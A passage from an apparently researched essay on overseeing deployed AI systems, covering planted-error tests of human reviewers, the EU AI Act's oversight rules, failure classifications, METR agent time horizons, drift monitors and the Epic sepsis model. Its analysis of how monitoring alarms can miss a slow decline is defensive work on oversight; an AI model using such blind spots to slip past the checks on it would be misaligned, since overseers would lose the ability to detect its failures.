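Planted errors, unlike the other designs, measure whether a check works. The hospital creates letters for invented patients, assigns some to the wrong queue, mixes them all with real letters and counts how many of the planted errors reviewers correct. The experiments with wrong advice used the same method. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. With a real error rate of 1%, the hospital would have to re-examine about 5,000 outputs to find 50 natural errors.

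Planted errors give an accurate catch rate only if they resemble the real ones. A letter wrongly placed in the routine queue is easy to spot if it is about chest pain, but harder if the crucial symptom appears on the second page. A good test of Deloitte's review would have planted a reference to a plausible book that does not exist. The hospital also has to remove every planted case before it can affect a patient or take up an appointment, and it should include correct outputs to see how often reviewers wrongly change them. When the real error rate is 1%, planting one error per 100 outputs roughly doubles the number of errors reviewers see. This may help keep them alert, but it may also make the measured catch rate higher than it would be without planted errors.

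Any of these designs can be combined with changes to what reviewers see. According to a news report in The ASCO Post, Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output, teaching radiologists how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Qazi and colleagues went on to test a similar remedy in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). According to the registry entry on DecenTrialz, the remedy gives physicians a baseline accuracy figure and then colours each case by confidence. Such colours can help only where the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, because an error with a high confidence score would appear in the reassuring colour.

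Measures that make reviewers more suspicious can also lead them to reject useful advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, warns of this bias, which is the opposite of automation bias. The hospital should therefore record every override and whether it was right. These records can later serve as a warning when the system changes.

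### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

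The article does not generally require a person to approve each output, so supervision can be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. In most uses, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

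These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for human reviewers. A supplier could respond to its passage on automation bias with an on-screen warning and a training course, yet clinicians in the experiments followed wrong advice after receiving either a warning or training. An organisation can measure whether its oversight is effective by planting errors and recording what share of them reviewers catch. That would be better evidence than a record that somebody clicked "approve".

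## Telling sudden failures from gradual ones

A catch rate that a hospital measured in March applies to its model and reviewers as they were then. By December the model may be making more errors, either gradually, because referral letters have changed, or suddenly, because someone replaced a piece of software. The hospital has time to measure a gradual decline and plan a repair, but only the checks already in place can limit the harm from a sudden one.

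### The engineering definitions

Reliability engineers distinguish sudden from gradual failures by whether anyone could have predicted them. According to IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary for industrial engineers that repeats the IEC's wording, sudden failures are those that "could not be anticipated by prior examination". A gradual failure results from a change over time in some characteristic of the item. Engineers may be able to anticipate it through examination or monitoring, and can sometimes avoid it through preventive maintenance. A tyre that hits a nail fails suddenly, while one whose tread wears below the legal depth fails gradually. These definitions date from the IEC's 1990 vocabulary and remain the usual starting point, although the IEC's *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary (IEV)* (2015) has replaced that vocabulary.

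A failure is partial if the item loses some of its required functions and complete if it loses all of them. Suppose the hospital's system sorts referral letters and also writes a short summary of each one for the nurse. There are then four cases:

| | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The summaries stop one morning, but sorting continues | The server crashes and both functions stop |
| Gradual | Sorting gets worse until it misses its requirement, while the summaries stay good | Both get worse until neither meets its requirement |

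In Rausand's classification, a sudden and complete failure is catastrophic, and a gradual and partial one is a degradation failure. The glossary in GlobalSpec's *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* also uses "catastrophic" this way, but Electropedia uses it to grade the severity of the consequences. A ten-minute server crash at night is sudden and complete but does little harm, while a slow decline in sorting can lead to deaths. A report by the standards body ISO avoids the ambiguity by calling sudden and complete failures "catalectic", a term for lines of verse that stop short, as IADC Lexicon's *Catalectic Failure* explains.

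The offshore oil and gas industry sorts failures into three classes in its shared records, known as OREDA. Rausand describes a critical failure as a sudden one that ends one or more fundamental functions. A degraded failure is gradual or partial and may become critical in time. An incipient failure is an imperfection that will probably lead to a degraded or critical failure unless someone corrects it. An item with an incipient failure still meets its requirement, so strictly it has not failed. The class is still useful because staff need a way to record that more and more letters are arriving without a blood result before any patient is put in the wrong queue.

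Statisticians distinguish hard failures, in which a product stops working, from soft ones, in which its performance passes a limit that somebody chose. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, define the time of a soft failure as

T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀},

where D(t) is the degradation at time t and D₀ is the limit. In one of their examples, lasers need more and more current to give the same light, and a laser fails when its current has risen by 10%. It still shines at that point.

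### What changes when a model gets worse

A stored model fails gradually because the world changes. General practitioners start writing letters with AI tools, the population ages, or a new guideline changes which symptoms consultants treat as urgent. This is not what IISE's glossary calls "wear-out failure", a term it reserves for processes inherent in the item, because a file of numbers has no such processes. An engineer can find wear by inspecting a tyre, but inspecting the model would not reveal this kind of failure, so the hospital has to look at the letters and the consultants' current answers.

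Sudden failures typically follow a broken data feed, a replaced model or an unfamiliar input. The laboratory that switched its haemoglobin unit one Monday had a broken feed. An unfamiliar input, such as the first letter about a new infection, is different because nothing in the system has changed, and the model would have misread that letter on its first day. Engineers call this a systematic failure. According to IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, such failures recur under particular conditions, testers can reproduce them by applying those conditions, and maintenance that modifies nothing will usually leave the cause in place. Reinstalling the same model will therefore not help, although fitting an identical new part often fixes a worn pump.

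The definitions leave out failures that happen abruptly but could have been predicted. If the laboratory had announced its new unit two months earlier, an engineer who read the notice could have predicted the overnight failure, which would then be neither sudden in the IEC's sense nor gradual. Many failures that follow a supplier's update are like this, so it helps to ask after each one whether a notice or a test beforehand would have revealed it.

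### Fast onset and late discovery

A failure that begins within a second can go undiscovered for weeks. Rausand separately classifies failures as evident or hidden, and notes that the moment of failure may be impossible to observe if a function deteriorates slowly or is dormant until needed.

| | Found quickly | Found late |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | A broken rate limiter at OpenAI returned error codes to customers | Anthropic's routing bug ran for a month before the first fix |
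| Gradual onset | Consultants re-read letters every month and see accuracy slipping | Reviewers grow less attentive during a year in which nobody plants errors to test them |

How long a fault goes unnoticed can matter more than how suddenly it begins. Suppose the haemoglobin fault sends two anaemic patients a week to the routine queue. If the hospital finds it after six weeks, 12 patients have waited too long. A gradual fault that grew evenly from none to two patients a week over the same six weeks would have delayed six. If a fault begins at a random moment and the next regular test is certain to catch it, it goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average, or three and a half days with a weekly test.

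Many sudden failures can also add up to what looks like a gradual one. Suppose a redesigned form lowers the model's accuracy from 92% to 80%. If the hospital's 40 practices send equal numbers of letters and adopt the form one practice per week, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points a week for 40 weeks. On a chart of overall accuracy, this would look like slow change in the world, but separate charts for each practice would show 40 abrupt drops.

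### How the chosen limit sets the failure date

Suppose now that the hospital requires an overall accuracy of at least 85%, in addition to its rule about urgent letters. The model starts at 92% and loses half a percentage point a month, so after t months its accuracy is

92 − 0.5t.

It reaches a limit of L per cent after (92 − L)/0.5 months. In the notation of Clark and colleagues, the degradation D(t) is 0.5t and the limit D₀ is 7 points, which the model reaches after 14 months. Other limits would have given other dates:

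| Required accuracy | Months until the model reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 |
| 88% | 8 |
| 85% | 14 |
| 80% | 24 |

The model and the letters are the same in every row. Clark and colleagues warn that applying different limits to the same degradation can produce very different failure times. Patients see no sudden change in month 14, when accuracy reaches the 85% limit. The model makes 145 errors per 1,000 letters in month 13, 150 in month 14 and 155 in month 15, compared with 80 at the start. The hospital should therefore base the limit on the harm errors cause, and write it down before the readings come in. A manager who relaxes it from 85% to 80% afterwards postpones the failure by ten months without improving the model.

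By following a decline, the hospital can estimate the date in advance, but this takes a lot of data. If consultants check 200 letters a month, a straight line through the first nine monthly readings gives the rate of decline with a margin of about half a point either way, which is as large as the rate itself. With 1,000 letters a month, the margin shrinks to about a quarter of a point, but the forecast date still ranges from roughly month 11 to month 23.

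Methods for worn parts also assume that damage accumulates, and Clark and colleagues note that analysts usually assume a degradation path never reverses. But a model's accuracy can recover without any repair. If the model misreads letters about winter infections, its accuracy may fall below 85% in January and return to 90% by April. Under the formula for T, the January dip counts as the failure, so the hospital has to decide whether its requirement applies to each month or to the whole year.

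### Failure rate over time and the bathtub curve

Engineers measure how a product's failure rate changes with age by dividing the failures in each period by the number of items still working at the start of that period. If 50 of 1,000 new pumps fail in their first month and 19 of the remaining 950 fail in their second, the monthly failure rate falls from 5% to 2%.

For many products, a graph of this rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. It is high at first, because items with manufacturing defects fail early. It then stays low and roughly constant for most of the product's life, and it climbs again as parts wear out. The Weibull distribution can describe any one of these stages. The share of items that survive to age t is

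S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. At a constant rate, an old item is as good as a new one. The ISO report says that this suits simple components, which give no warning before they fail.

A group's failure rate can fall even if nothing in the group becomes more reliable. Suppose half the pumps have a 20% chance of failing each month and the other half a 2% chance, and neither chance changes. In the first month, 11% of the pumps fail. In the thirteenth, only 3.4% of the remaining pumps fail, because most of the bad ones have already failed.

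The early part of the bathtub curve applies fairly well to software. Users find bugs soon after a release, and the failure rate falls as developers fix them. The product itself improves, because developers change it instead of discarding bad copies. Each new version can introduce new faults and start the early period again. The flat part applies if the model and its operating conditions stay the same, because the same share of letters will then go wrong. The final rise has no counterpart in the model itself. Failures may well become more frequent as the world changes, but not because the model has aged, since a newly installed copy of the old model will fail just as often.

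### A constant failure rate for long agent tasks

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to AI agents, with the length of a task in place of age. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives them software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

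Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. The probability of completing a task of t human minutes is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

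T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322.

By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

The best agent in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise, to the 0.322 that a constant failure rate implies. He offered the constant rate as a simple baseline, not an exact law. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant rate implies about three times.

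Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.093. A constant rate with the same 50% horizon would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

### METR's fitted curve

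Both figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are readings from a curve that METR fits to an agent's results on all the tasks. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula for the probability of success that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.59, a very gentle slope. The table compares that curve with a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon:

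| Task length for a person | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

On METR's curve, the agent fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. The fitting method may explain part of this gentle slope. A steep curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing the data so that the model counted as passing every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

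Until March 2026, METR's calculation also penalized steep slopes, which generally lowered 80% horizons. METR now regards the penalty as a mistake, but the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 date from before the correction. They are also imprecise, since METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the lower end, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to METR's figure of 27 minutes. The original task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, which METR (2026) later raised to 31.

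Researchers also disagree about whether the 80% figures are too low or too high. METR's note finds that reasonable alternative curves as much as double them for recent models. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are roughly ten times too high, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A buyer who needs 80% reliability should test the agent on their own tasks before relying on either estimate.

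### Replies to Ord

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. Most recent models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the value for people was about 0.37. He took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, and that this effect is stronger in people. The Weibull curve fitted the data better than METR's curve for seven of the 14 models and worse for the other seven.

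In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the argument and gave up the constant rate, but Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him. He had expected its shape to be closer to the human one because of its two horizons, whose ratio of 0.093 corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 0.48, but the fitted shape was similar to that of other agents. He also pointed out that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's curve, and that the data can't be used to tell which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

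Ord may have conceded too much. The mixture of good and bad pumps showed that a population's failure rate can fall even when no single item's rate does. The same can happen with tasks, since some two-hour tasks suit an agent and others don't. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce METR's curve exactly whenever the curve's β is 1 or less, which means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.093 is therefore evidence against a single rate for all tasks, but not against a constant rate within each task.

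Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a similar two-hour task once. The task length at which it completes both of two runs half the time should then be half its 50% horizon, the length at which it completes a single run half the time. If the failure rate fell during a task, the agent would be less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new one, and this two-run horizon would be shorter than half the 50% horizon. If the rate rose, it would be longer than half.

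Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the 95% interval pointed to a falling rate. For the five leading models on the original task set, comparisons between runs launched at different times pointed to a rising rate. On the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. When only tasks that people had completed while being timed were included, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, which cannot be checked with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao acknowledges that long tasks may instead be harder for agents than their length suggests.

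A model with no failure rate per minute can also explain the data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much like a chess rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). This is METR's curve with β equal to 1, and it makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, about the ratio Ord reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

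METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, favour explanations based on differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the same constant failure rate applied to all these tasks, six runs of a task would all have the same outcome on at most 7% of them. Many of an agent's failures seem to be systematic, so someone who tests similar tasks beforehand can anticipate them. If the failure rate were constant within a task, the agent's progress would not help predict failure, as with a component that stays as good as new until it breaks.

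The difference matters when deciding whether to let an agent try again. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task, and its user divides the work into four equal parts and checks each one. If the agent fails at a constant rate, each part succeeds with probability 0.5^(1/4), or 84%. Allowing one more attempt at a failed part raises that part's chance of success to 97%, and the whole task then succeeds 90% of the time. But if half of such tasks contain a part that the agent can never do, a second attempt doesn't help and the success rate stays at 50%. Running a failed part several more times will usually show which case applies.

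## Monitoring a deployed system for both kinds of failure

Repeated runs show how an agent fails on its user's current tasks, but the results no longer apply if the tasks change or the supplier replaces the model. Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in use, so that somebody notices such changes before they do much harm. A monitor should catch both sudden and gradual failures, but a comparison that catches one kind quickly can miss the other.

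### Three kinds of change

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If x is an input, such as a referral letter, and y is the correct output, such as "urgent", then three quantities can change:

- P(x), the mix of inputs. A care home opens nearby, and the hospital receives more letters about very old patients. Consultants would still judge each letter as they did before.
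- P(y), the frequency of each outcome. In a bad winter, a larger share of the letters is urgent.
- P(y | x), the relation between the two. A new guideline tells consultants to treat as urgent a symptom that used to put a patient in the "soon" queue, so the same letter now has a different correct answer.

In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) call a change in the mix of inputs feature drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept drift. They note that feature drift may be harmless, since the model may handle the new mix equally well. Concept drift usually makes the model worse.

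The three kinds overlap. Suppose urgent letters rise from 600 in 9,000 to 1,200 in 9,000, while urgent and other letters each read as they always did. The odds that any particular letter is urgent are then higher by a factor of

(1,200/7,800) / (600/8,400) = 2.15.

A letter that the model scores at 0.04 now has about an 8% chance of being urgent. It stays in the routine queue because its score is below the hospital's threshold of 0.05, even though that chance is above 5%.

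### Late and missing answers

Comparing the system's outputs with the correct answers can reveal harmful drift, but those answers often arrive late or never. It may take four months to learn whether a patient with a vague letter had cancer. An accuracy chart based on final diagnoses would then show how the system handled letters from four months earlier, and a sudden failure would take that long to appear.

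The first diagnoses to arrive also make the model look more accurate than it is. Patients in the urgent queue have their tests within two weeks, so their diagnoses come early. If the model wrongly puts an urgent letter in the routine queue, that patient's diagnosis will be among the last.

Engineers therefore watch substitutes. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works on monitoring and explain that changes in the inputs and in the model's predictions often stand in for accuracy. Another substitute is the model's own confidence. If a two-class model picks the likelier class each time and its probabilities pᵢ are well calibrated, its expected accuracy on n new inputs is

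(1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

With an average of 0.93 over 1,000 letters, the hospital would expect about 930 right answers without checking any of them. But suppose a guideline changes the correct answer for 80 letters that the model used to get right. The estimate would still be 930 because the model and the letters are the same, but the true number would be 850. Any other quantity that depends only on the inputs and an unchanged model would also stay the same. When only the relation between inputs and answers changes, the hospital needs new answers to detect it, such as those of consultants who read a random sample of letters each week.

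### Two alarms in a shop's monitoring system

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor that the American retailer Target uses for its product search and recommendations. Clicks and purchases can take days to reveal a problem, so the monitor uses a language model, OpenAI's o3, as a judge. Every four hours it samples products, and the judge scores each recommendation from 1 to 10. Scores of 3 or below count as alerts. A separate module stores the average score and the share of alerts from every run, and makes two comparisons:

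| Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
| Current run with the past 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or alerts up 15 percentage points | Score down 2.5 points, or alerts up 25 percentage points |
| Past 7 days with the past 30 days | Score down 1 point, or alerts up 10 percentage points | Score down 2 points, or alerts up 20 percentage points |

The first comparison also flags a sudden rise of 2 points, because in a stable system a jump in quality is more likely to come from a data fault than from an improvement.

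Suppose every run has equal weight and the average score has been steady at 8. If it falls to 5 overnight, the next run is 3 points below the 7-day baseline, and the first alarm immediately raises a critical alert.

Now suppose that the score instead falls by 0.1 points a day. The 7-day average describes the system as it was about 3.5 days ago, so the current run is only about 0.35 points below it, far from the 1.5-point limit. The 30-day average describes the system as it was about 15 days ago. Once the decline has lasted 30 days, the gap between the two baselines is

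0.1 × (15 − 3.5) = 1.15 points,

which is above the second alarm's limit of 1 point. The gap actually passes 1 point after about 20 days, when the score has already fallen by 2.

Both baselines move, so both eventually adapt to the failure. The first alarm stops three and a half days after the overnight fall of 3 points, because by then half of the 7-day baseline consists of low scores. The second alarm starts on about the third day and stops on about the twentieth, although the recommendations have not improved. A decline of 0.08 points a day never produces a gap of more than 0.92 points, so the score could fall by 3.2 points in 40 days without triggering either comparison of scores, though the comparisons of alert shares might detect it. The hospital can avoid this by adding a third comparison, with a fixed baseline from the month when it last validated the system.

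Nesen and colleagues describe the limits as the operators' initial choices and have not yet measured how long the alarms take or how often they are false. They found the two defects they report through low scores on particular recommendations, so these finds are not evidence for the drift alarms. On 419 recommendations that people had labelled, the version of the judge in use flagged 58% of the bad ones, and 53% of its flags were right. If the judge's error rates stay about the same from week to week, a fall in the score can still reveal a real change.

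### False alarms and delay

Every alarm limit is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest fall in accuracy that a monitor can detect from n checked answers. Rearranged, it gives the number of answers needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁:

n = ((z σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / (p₀ − p₁))²,

where σ is √(p(1 − p)) for each accuracy, z depends on the permitted chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of catching the fall. Suppose the hospital's model is normally right on 92% of letters, the requirement is 85%, and consultants check 50 letters a week:

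| Chance of a false alarm in each test | Letters needed | Time to collect them | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 114 | 2.3 weeks | About one a year |
| 1% | 177 | 3.5 weeks | One in 7 years |
| 0.1% | 265 | 5.3 weeks | One in 100 years |

A stricter limit more than doubles the delay in detecting a moderate fall in accuracy, but large falls are easy to catch with either limit. If accuracy drops to 50% overnight, the hospital can use a rule that raises an alarm when six or more of the last 15 letters are wrong. Any given set of 15 letters has less than a 0.1% chance of triggering the alarm at 92% accuracy and an 85% chance at 50%. The consultants read 15 letters in about two days. It therefore makes sense to run a short test for large falls alongside a long test for small ones.

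When setting the acceptable chance of a false alarm per check, staff must also consider how often the monitor runs. Target's system makes two comparisons for each of five kinds of recommendation six times a day, for a total of 60 checks a day. If each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, staff would get one about every 17 days.

Some alarms correctly report a change that does no harm. If customers' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, a standard test comparing two months with 100,000 customers each will usually call a 0.2-year shift in average age significant. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. An alarm reports that younger users are visiting fewer pages. The cause might be an advertising campaign that brought in older shoppers, a rival's sale that changed how younger users behave, or a change of data format that corrupted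 the count. The statistic is the same in all three cases, but only the last two need a repair. Staff who receive many harmless alarms may stop reading them, so the alarm threshold for an input should reflect how much a change in that input would affect the outputs.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how quickly models become outdated. They took 32 sets of records about weather, airport delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and fitted four types of model to each. Every model trained on one year of data and then made predictions for a later date. If it trained up to time t₀ and its age at the test was d days, its relative error was

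E(d) = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training. They repeated this 20,000 times with random dates and ages.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 model-dataset combinations. Some declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate. In a third pattern, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became much more variable, so a chart of the median error would have shown little change.

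These results don't fully support Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not entirely explain. A fixed model's expected error is its average loss over the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, so it stays the same unless that distribution changes. The datasets had no abrupt changes in the quantity that the models predicted, but the inputs or their relation to that quantity could still have changed. The comparison does show that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, so the size of a drift is a poor guide to the damage.

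The 91% figure is also not a failure rate for deployed systems. Eleven of the 32 datasets covered share prices and 15 covered airports in one country, so many of the combinations were not independent. For share prices, the measure can rise simply because the price rises. If a price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error quadruples.

The models in this study were small and predicted numbers, but other kinds of models also decline with age. In *Dyport*, a benchmark for software that suggests new links between biomedical concepts, every model trained on data up to 2015 did gradually worse on each later year up to 2022.

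### The Epic sepsis model

Some systems are unreliable at a particular site from the first day, and only monitoring there reveals it. Epic Systems supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

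The researchers found that Epic's sepsis prediction model scored 0.63 at distinguishing stays with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Part of the disagreement was about which stays counted as sepsis. One of the researchers objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

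Other sites got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These are differences between places, not signs of ageing, but they matter in the same way, because a hospital that relied on the supplier's figure would not have known how well the model worked on its own patients.

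Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version kept running silently in the background, which allowed a comparison on the same patients:

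| Measure, range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. It recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. If each score above the threshold is counted separately, staff would have to follow up 24 to 69 of them to find one case that began within the next four hours. Temporarily silencing repeat alarms can reduce this burden.

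The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the evaluation excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model would have caught about 42% of cases if they were included.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore miss far more cases, or get far more alarms, than it expected.

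Even the recorded diagnoses used to judge the alarms depended partly on what doctors did. The 2026 study's definition of sepsis required failing organs, plus a laboratory culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. An alarm that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics can therefore help make the patient a recorded case, which makes the alarm look correct. This effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels when the new version was introduced. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, discrimination fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The study did not test whether the alarms improved patients' health.

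Organisations can keep using an old model after a better one is released. According to Epic, 95 organisations used the second version in August 2025, four years after the first evaluation, and more than 100 still used the first.

### Detecting trouble without correct answers

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that looks for disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. As with the underspecified models that differ only in their random seed, many versions can fit the training data equally well. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. D3M works in three steps:

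1. During training, the last layer of the model learns a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. Each draw from that range gives a slightly different version.
2. Before release, the monitor takes a batch of familiar inputs, draws many versions and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. It repeats this for many batches to learn what is normal.
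3. In use, it does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is above, say, 90% of the normal values.

Suppose that in 90% of familiar batches of 50 letters, the highest disagreement is at most 12%, and the hospital sets an alarm for anything above that. A new batch that reaches 20% triggers the alarm without anyone reading a letter. By design, about one familiar batch in ten also triggers it.

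The researchers compared D3M with other methods on data where they knew that the model did worse. The closest competitor was Detectron, which needs the original training data and extra training during use. The table shows the share of batches in which each method detected the problem:

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
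| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M is roughly as good as Detectron and easier to run, especially where privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping the training data. But its detection rate varies widely on small samples. On the heart disease records, the rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions.

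Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test whether D3M avoids false alarms. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When they trained it on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on a growing share of older patients, its performance fell clearly and D3M raised the alarm. All the other methods did too, so the second result does not show an advantage for D3M.

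D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. If a new guideline changes the right answers but the letters stay the same, the versions will disagree exactly as much as before. The hospital can use D3M to decide when consultants should read extra letters, but not to replace their regular sample.

### Steady quality scores and falling accuracy

Language models offer other substitutes for accuracy, such as whether repeated answers agree and whether the written reasoning contradicts itself. Şenol tested whether these give early warning in conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events such as a delivery to a warehouse and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the right answer every time. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini:

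| Measure | First 5 turns | Last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
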